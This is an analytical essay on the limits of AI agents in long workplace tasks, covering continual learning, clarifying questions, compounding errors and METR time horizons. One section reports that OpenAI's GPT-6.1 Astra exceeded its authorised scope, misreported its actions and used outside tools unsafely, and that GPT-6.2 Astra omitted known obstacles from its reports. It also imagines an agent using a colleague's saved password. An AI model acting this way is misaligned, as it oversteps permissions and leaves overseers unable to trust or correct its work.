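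A comment under Patel's essay replies more directly that, with enough varied training, models might become so good at learning within the context window that they could enter an unfamiliar workplace, work out what to do, and keep notes for themselves. Continual learning would then not require changing the weights. AISI also lists longer or better-used context windows as one way to improve learning on the job, along with quick ways to adapt a model's weights to a particular use. Some experts it interviewed thought that AI could not automate most cognitive work without continual learning.

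*EdgeBench* provides some evidence that agents do learn during a job. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, large software projects and office work such as finance and law, and they took human experts an average of 57 hours. Agents could submit their work to a hidden judge, get feedback and try again. Averaged over all tasks, the best score *S* reached by time *t* closely followed the curve

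*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ_d / *t*)^β)

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the highest score the agent would ever reach, *t*ₘᵢ_d is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. With β = 1 and a halfway time of three hours, an agent would reach two-thirds of its maximum after six hours and 80% after twelve. Agents that continued one long run also did better than agents that restarted independently, so they were using what they had found out and not just making more attempts.

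This supports the comment's reply up to a point. The curve tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, so it wouldn't show if an agent lost track of its task after eight hours. The testers also chose tasks with frequent and informative feedback, whereas the director may tell the agent what was wrong with the report only once a quarter, or correct it herself without telling the agent. And the agents learned within a single run, but Patel is concerned with skills that last from one job to the next.

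Notes are also better suited to some lessons than others. "Use the second refunds file" fits in one line, and an agent that finds the line next quarter can follow it. The biologist's ability to recognize a macrophage is harder to put into words. An agent could keep a folder of labelled slides and look at them each time, but a worker learns to make hundreds of such judgments, and the folders would have to fit in the context window alongside the work.

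Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as learning within the context window has since GPT-3. He predicted that AI companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that matching humans at it might take another five to ten years. GPT-6 Astra's notes address a narrower problem, since OpenAI presents them as a way to continue a long session after the window fills up. That would help the agent finish this quarter's report, but would not by itself teach it how the company works.

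## Tasks whose requirements are not written down

Even an agent that remembered everything about a job would have to work from the request it received. The sales director's request for the quarterly report didn't mention that the board will use the report to decide the future of the German office, that she cares more about the regional table than the charts, or that only the finance department may contact customers about refunds. Her request is an underspecified task, meaning that its written instructions leave out something the agent needs to do the job acceptably. The agent lacks knowledge of her wishes here, rather than of facts about the company such as an unrecorded merger.

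Benchmark questions leave far fewer requirements unstated, because graders need a fixed standard. A competition problem contains everything that determines its answer. Many tests of professional work are almost as complete. IBTimes UK reports that each assignment in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, comes with a detailed brief.

Suppose the director's request leaves four choices open, and the agent guesses each one correctly 70% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the agent gets all four right only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Thinking longer about the request may not improve these odds, because "sales" can mean orders or invoices and her sentence fits both. To do better, the agent needs other evidence, such as last quarter's report, or an answer from the director.

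Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort the missing information into four kinds.

| Missing information | Example request | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | Who will read it, and how long it should be |
| Constraint | "List top customers." | What counts as "top" |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where to find it |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and by email or chat |

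### What agents lose, and how much asking restores

To measure the effect of such gaps, Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could already do and deleted one or two details from the instructions. One set of 100 tasks came from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on all 100. With details deleted, it succeeded on 47. It succeeded on 78 when it could question a language model that played the user and knew the missing details.

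The size of the first drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, since agents had always failed half of them without the deleted detail. The recovery is more informative because the simulated user could have supplied every missing detail, yet asking made up for only 31 of the 53 lost successes.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on 500 real software faults. Agents received the full fault report, only a short summary of it, or the summary and access to a simulated user who had the full report. In the third setting, the instructions required the agent to ask questions. Interaction raised the share of faults repaired by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, while an older open model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 54%. The benefit of asking could be smaller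 in practice, because the summaries contained less code and fewer error messages than vague reports from real users usually do, and the simulated user may have been unusually cooperative.

For an appendix to *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI tested GPT-5 on office tasks with the instructions cut to 42% of their original length on average. The researchers removed advice on how to approach the work, details of the expected format, and directions to particular data in the attached files. Professional graders rated GPT-5's work lower than with the full instructions, and the model had particular trouble working out the context. Some of the missing guidance could still be recovered from the files, so part of the problem was that GPT-5 failed to find or infer information available to it.

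An agent that can ask questions must notice when a requirement is missing, judge whether it matters, ask a useful question in time, and change its work in response to the answer.

### Noticing that something is missing

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the first step separately. They gave agents either the full report or the summary, chosen at random, and allowed them to ask questions. With a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of the summaries and asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full reports.

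Most other models were much worse at telling the summaries from the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, even with the strongest encouragement. Llama 3.1, when encouraged, asked about more than 90% of both the summaries and the full reports. These models seemed to ask or not ask regardless of how much detail they were given. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so they would have missed an agent that explored the code first and asked later.

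Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail in a request with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could hurt agents' performance more than deleting the detail. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption about what the vague phrase meant, and sometimes noticed a missing detail more easily.

Other gaps appear only once the work has begun. The tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, contain missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent discovers as it explores. Some agents were confident in a wrong belief and did not notice a gap. Others recognised their uncertainty but still made errors.

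### Judging whether a gap matters

A question costs the user time and may hold up the work, so an agent should not ask about everything. Pu and colleagues hold that it should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of getting it. In a simple case, let *q* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* the time a wrong guess would waste, and *c* the time it takes to get an answer. The agent should ask if

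*qL* > *c*

If the agent has a 30% chance of misunderstanding "sales" and a mistake would waste an hour, the expected loss is 18 minutes, so a five-minute question is worth asking. If it has the same chance of choosing the wrong chart colours and changing them takes two minutes, it should guess. This rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate the chance of a mistake (*q*) and the time it would waste (*L*) for requirements it may barely understand.

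Models differ widely in how often they ask questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and solved 32 more tasks than it did without questions. Opus 4.5 asked in only 73% of attempts but still solved 31 more. On a set of programming tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and did no better, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%.

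Instructions about the user's availability also changed how agents behaved. Over 300 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help. It asked 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Its average score for partial progress rose by about 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second. Asking fewer questions left more of the work undone, although the average gain per question was larger.

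Scale AI's HiL-Bench penalizes agents for asking too much and for asking too little. Precision, *P*, is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall, *R*, is the share of the obstacles it asks about. The score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With four obstacles in a task, an agent that asks ten questions and covers all four scores 0.57, while one that asks two good questions and misses the other two obstacles scores 0.67. This prevents an agent from getting a high score by asking about everything. But in a real job it may be much worse to miss an obstacle than to ask a few unnecessary questions.

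### Asking a useful question in time

The best questions in the software experiment were about things that the user knew and the agent couldn't find out on its own. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked how the program should behave. DeepSeek-v2 asked immediately, often about technical details that a user might not know. Qwen 3 Coder needed six questions on average to learn about as much as Claude Sonnet 4 learned from four. Pu and colleagues used a language model to classify faults in agents' questions, and the most common was combining several questions into one.

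The timing of the missing information also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the agents' ability to ask questions and supplied the missing detail at set points in the work, with messages such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." They ran agents more than 6,000 times in total, using 84 of Pu and colleagues' tasks.

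The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas. Each figure is the average chance of at least one success in three attempts.

| When the agent got the detail | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks take six to 20 actions, so the 10% mark comes after only one or two, and an agent has to learn the goal almost at once. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If *C* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail, the detail keeps at most 1 − *C* of its original value. Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, but only some steps depend on a particular data source. The model assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, which is true of sending an email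 to a customer but not of editing a table in a draft.

The results don't fully support the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On programming tasks with a missing constraint, agents succeeded 68% of the time when they learned the constraint 90% of the way through, and 56% when they never learned it. Some of the groups were small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

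In 300 further sessions, set in a simulated company, agents could decide for themselves when to ask questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through the work. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average at the halfway point. By that stage in the earlier experiment, which used different tasks, answers about the goal had lost most of their value. The rates vary between tests. When Pu and colleagues used tasks from the simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts and Sonnet 4.5 in 79%.

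### Using the answer

Getting the missing information doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, got the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 extracted almost the same amount of information from the user, yet Sonnet repaired 39.6% of the faults and Haiku 26.8%. Sonnet was also better at programming, which may explain some of the difference.

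In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied what happens when a user reveals the requirements gradually. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user supply at most one piece per message. The tasks included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. They tested 15 models, with ten conversations for each instruction, and compared the results with those from the same models when given the whole instruction at once.

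In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, so a model might answer three hours. In the last message, the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the correct answer five hours. A model that has already answered three would have to revise that.

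Models' performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces across several messages. When the same pieces came in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the cause. Models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those first answers. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse than before, but the difference between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled.

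Laban and Hayashi included two reasoning models to test the effect of extra thinking, and their performance fell too. OpenAI's o3 lost 36% of its performance and DeepSeek's R1 lost 39%, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1 and 42% for GPT-4o. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later confuse with what the user had said. But the experiment compared different models and didn't vary how long any one of them thought. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at revising their answers.

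When the user repeated all the requirements in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%. It scored 91% when given the same list without the earlier conversation, so that conversation still interfered with its work after it had all the information. If the director has corrected the sales report several times, starting over with a complete list of her requirements may work better than correcting it again.

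### Limits the user didn't spell out

Requests also leave out most of what an agent may not do. If the German sales file is missing, the agent might find a colleague's saved password and use it to get the file from the German office's system. The director never prohibited this, but a human employee would know to ask first. She can reject a draft with the wrong layout, but an agent that wrongly assumes it has permission may do harm before she sees anything.

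OpenAI had trouble with such limits in GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 it shelved the model's planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

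The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. To an agent, a missing permission may look much like any other obstacle. A more persistent agent can therefore finish more jobs and also break more unstated rules. Some of the limits in OpenAI's tests may have been explicit, in which case the model disobeyed stated rules rather than failing to infer unstated ones.

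OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company says the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model on general release, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Such omissions make it harder for the user to correct a wrong guess. If the agent doesn't mention that the German file was missing, the director has no reason to ask where the figures came from.

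### Complete briefs that agents still failed

Unwritten requirements cannot explain most of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index. The professional who had done each job supplied its brief and files, and Mazeika and colleagues asked these freelancers for clarification or missing materials when needed. The best agent still failed nearly all the projects in 2025. Clarification would not have helped the agent that delivered the eight-second video. The later rise in scores did not come from agents asking better questions, because they had no client to ask.

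A brief that is enough for a professional can still leave a lot unsaid. A client who orders a 3D model of a house doesn't write that every view should show the same house. Even the detailed checklists that Mazeika and colleagues first tried missed some professional standards. Some of the work that evaluators rejected for poor quality may have come from agents that didn't know those standards, and some from agents that knew them but lacked the skill to meet them. The evaluators' categories don't separate the two, but the obvious faults suggest that lack of skill was often enough to make a project fail.

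### Whether working out what a client wants is reasoning

One could object that a good employee infers most unstated requirements, and that inference is a kind of reasoning. Agents clearly can fill some gaps themselves. When Pu and colleagues removed only background context from MCP-Atlas tasks, Opus 4.5 still succeeded on 92% of them without asking, compared with 37% when a constraint was missing. The 92% figure is imprecise because few of the tasks lacked context. In the software experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 partly made up for the short summaries by exploring the code and trying several repairs.

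Deliberation may also help an agent realise that it needs to ask. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with several methods of organising its work, and it asked most often when it had to write a plan. When a user was available, planning and self-review gave the best results, about 18%, on tasks that agents couldn't complete without the missing detail. On easier tasks, these more elaborate methods sometimes hindered the agent.

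Training can improve this judgment too. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well. The model became better at seeking help and completed more tasks, including in fields outside its training. According to the paper, it learned to recognise uncertainty that it couldn't resolve and to act on it. Knowing when to ask may therefore be a learnable reasoning skill that developers have so far trained too little.

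The objection is weaker when the available evidence fits several requirements equally well. Last quarter's report may show that the board wants figures net of refunds, but not that the director has since changed her mind about the regional table. Suppose the agent has four open choices and a 70% chance of guessing each one correctly. Its chance of getting all four right is 24%. If the old report raises the odds to 95% for two of the choices, that chance rises to 44%. If the director then answers questions about the other two, and the agent uses her answers correctly, it rises to 90%.

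## Errors that accumulate over many steps

Even when an agent knows exactly what the sales director wants, producing the quarterly report might take 100 steps, such as opening a file, matching a refund to an order or copying a total into a table. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will make at least one mistake in more than half of its reports.

### How small error rates multiply

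Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs an error. The chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is then *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the longest task that the agent can complete at that rate:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

When *s* is 50%, the answer is the agent's 50% horizon, measured here in steps.

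| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The way errors compound looks discouraging for long jobs, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that compounding also magnifies small gains in accuracy. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. Scores on short questions can therefore level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing.

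Repair changes the result in the same way. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, and suppose the agent catches and fixes a share *d* of its errors before they do any damage. The rate of lasting errors falls to *e*(1 − *d*), and the 50% horizon becomes roughly

*n* ≈ 0.69 / (*e*(1 − *d*))

An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps if it repairs none of its errors, 138 if it repairs half, and 693 if it repairs 90%. The last few errors matter most, because repairing 95% instead of 90% doubles the horizon. They are also the hardest to catch, since a model tends to miss mistakes that come from its own misunderstandings. If the agent can't detect a fifth of its errors, it can repair at most 80% of them, and rechecking can't extend its horizon beyond about 346 steps.

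Deliberation could help by making errors rarer or catching more of them. The model is crude in other ways, because some mistakes are harmless, some steps are much harder than others, and one error can make the next more likely.

### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. To isolate execution, they gave each model the knowledge it needed, in the form of a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. They also supplied the plan, as a sequence of those words. In each turn, the model got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

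They first tested openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which they told to answer without thinking. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its attempts. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models completed more turns before failing, although the small ones had all the knowledge the task needed.

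Accuracy on individual turns fell as the sequence went on, contrary to the simple model. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones and chose how many were wrong. At turn 100, models given an error-free history were somewhat less accurate than at the start, so length did some harm. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, so it is more likely to make a mistake when the text already contains many.

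When Sinha and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, earlier mistakes no longer lowered later accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the final total. Without writing out any reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. The table shows the most words each reasoning model could add up while getting at least 80% of the totals right. The last column gives the accuracy per step needed to reach 80% with that many words, if errors were independent and the model corrected none.

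| Model | Words in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

DeepSeek's R1, which is built on V3, managed more than 100 steps. Sinha and colleagues also tested whether any extra computation would work as well. They had Gemma3 12B answer many times without reasoning, using as many tokens as a written chain of thought, and took the most common answer. This helped only slightly, so the benefit came from working through the steps in order.

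Accumulating errors are the clearest case in which reasoning eased one of the limits on autonomous work. The experiments held the plan and the knowledge constant and compared models with and without thinking. Models that answered at once could not reliably do seven additions, while those that reasoned first could do hundreds or thousands.

Thinking mainly reduced the error rate *e*. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The thinking models stopped making extra mistakes, but the measure doesn't show that they fixed the old ones. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck the whole sum at every turn. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first but ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made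 arithmetic errors while doing it.

It is also unclear how much the thinking itself helped to remove self-conditioning. The models' reasoning on each turn didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have been less exposed to their mistakes. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning. Hiding earlier turns works when only the latest total matters, but an agent writing a sales report may need a decision it made two hours ago.

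An agent would normally add up 2,000 numbers with a short program, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also looked for similar behaviour in records of failed agents from three more realistic tests, where agents answered research questions, did chores in a simulated household or shopped online. They estimate that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that judging them is subjective. In one, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. The records don't show how often thinking would have prevented these failures.

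### Finding errors by running the plan

A dispute over puzzles partly shows how reasoning and tools can work together to repair errors. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models failed on long versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when given the correct method. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a limit of the models' reasoning.

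Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, replied that the models were failing at execution. A tower of 13 disks takes 8,191 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has a 44% chance of making them all without an error. At about eight tokens per move, the answer would also exceed the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed to write.

Khan and colleagues then tried a different puzzle, in which pairs of characters cross a river in a small boat. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini sometimes labeled solvable versions impossible. When they could run code, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved the small versions. On a version with 20 pairs, both models began with a flawed plan. GPT-4o ran its plan and returned an invalid solution. o4-mini simulated its plan, detected that it failed, and switched to another that worked.

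In terms of the formula, o4-mini raised its repair rate *d* by getting evidence from outside its own chain of thought. This is one example from a short commentary, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning. Repair is also easy in puzzles, because the agent can learn immediately from a simulation that a move breaks the rules.

### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. Its tasks cover software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and a program can score all of them. METR has agents attempt the tasks and fits a curve to each model's results:

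*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *S*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *S* is one half. An agent with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person three hours, but the agent itself does not necessarily work for that long.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models.

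| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The first reasoning model had ten times the horizon of GPT-4. This is consistent with deliberation making errors rarer, but 21 months of other improvements also separate the two models.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model could do some of the hardest tasks available, which left few to measure the limit of its ability. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to METR (2026), the change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. It also reduced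 the estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

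The same increase in human time doesn't always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

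METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, few limits on resources and few "punishing" tasks. An agent has a chance to repair a mistake that has no serious consequences, but not one like emailing the wrong figures to the board.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of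 the designs useful.

Data from real work also suggest shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, and concludes that agents manage much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart implies. The horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Part of the gap may come from the companies' tasks being less clearly specified rather than from accumulated errors.

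### A half-life for agents

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the *p*ⁿ model is the explanation. If an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate falls exponentially:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. An agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord saw a constant hazard rate as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

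Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about a seventieth. At the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. This held up fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The prediction fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, where METR's curve gives 80%. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 gave an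 even lower ratio of 0.07.

Opus 4.5 therefore failed more short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 24 hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within each task, but across all tasks the 50% horizon is about 3 hours 25 minutes and the 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. The difficult tasks cause most of the early failures, and the easy ones produce most of the successes at greater lengths. A wider spread of difficulty lowers the ratio further. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

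Measurement could also account for some of the mismatch. Estimates for a single model are noisy, especially at the 80% level. If difficulty barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found, a model's success rate barely changes either, and the task length at which it drops to 80% is hard to locate.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, a new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard to change:

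*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. The estimates for AI models were all below 1 and mostly near 0.6, while the estimate for people was 0.37. A falling hazard would be encouraging for long jobs, because an agent that had got through the first hour would be more likely to get through the second. But a *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, well above the 0.09 for Opus 4.5, and Ord said that model's results puzzled him.

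He also warned that there isn't enough data to determine how long a task agents can complete with high reliability. The new curve and METR's fit the existing results about equally well, but the new curve puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, at one-twentieth of what METR's implies. Much paid work needs a success rate nearer 99% than 50%.

### Repeating the same task

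A falling curve across many tasks doesn't show that the risk of failure falls within any one of them. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves this for METR's curve. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for Opus 4.5, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk of failure could have produced the same curve, and so could tasks whose risk rises.

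Running an agent several times on the same task shows whether its failures are confined to certain tasks or spread across all of them. An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts may always succeed on 60% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it may have a 60% chance on every task. Its chance of completing a randomly chosen task four times out of four is 60% in the first case and only 13% in the second. The chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed is called pass^*k*. Shunyu Yao and colleagues used this measure in 2024 in tau-bench, a test of agents that serve simulated customers.

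METR's agents are quite consistent across repeated attempts at the same task. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Another 2026 analysis that Zhao describes, by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, estimated that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is, on average, about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. At that ratio, a one-hour horizon shrinks to about 25 minutes.

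Under a constant hazard, it would shrink to 15 minutes, because doing a 15-minute job four times carries the same risk as doing a one-hour job once. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao uses the comparison to test whether the hazard rises or falls with task length. If two successes in a row at length *t* are as likely as one success at length 2*t*, the hazard is constant. If the two successes are more likely, the risk of failure per minute rises with task length.

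None of Zhao's main estimates clearly supported a falling hazard. For the five leading models tested on METR's original tasks, comparisons between attempts made at different times all suggested a rising hazard. The evidence was weaker on the newer tasks. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

The results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as the assumption that separate attempts at a task don't influence each other. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, though Zhao checked the proofs. A rising hazard could mean that errors cause further errors, as they did in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Telling these explanations apart would require running agents on the same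 task at several lengths.

If an agent nearly always fails on the same tasks, the cause is more likely to be something the agent lacks than bad luck at one of hundreds of steps. This matters to an employer because a second attempt won't provide what is missing.

### Length and success on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index records how many hours each project took the professional who completed it, so it can be used to test whether length predicts failure outside METR's technical tasks. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human working time and calculated each model's success rate per group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. If errors accumulated with human hours, the rates should have fallen steeply. An agent with a five-hour half-life, for example, would succeed on 50% of five-hour projects and 6% of 20-hour ones. The Center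 concluded that time horizons don't describe this kind of work.

The reason seems to be that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how difficult it is for an agent. The Center gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that a skilled person does quickly but current agents can't do. Agents can do some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. In the *p*ⁿ model, *n* is the number of steps the agent takes and *p* depends on the kind of step. An agent that often mishears notes will fail a short transcription, while one that writes good code may finish a long programming job. Across 23 categories of work, such differences in *p* can hide the effect of *n*.

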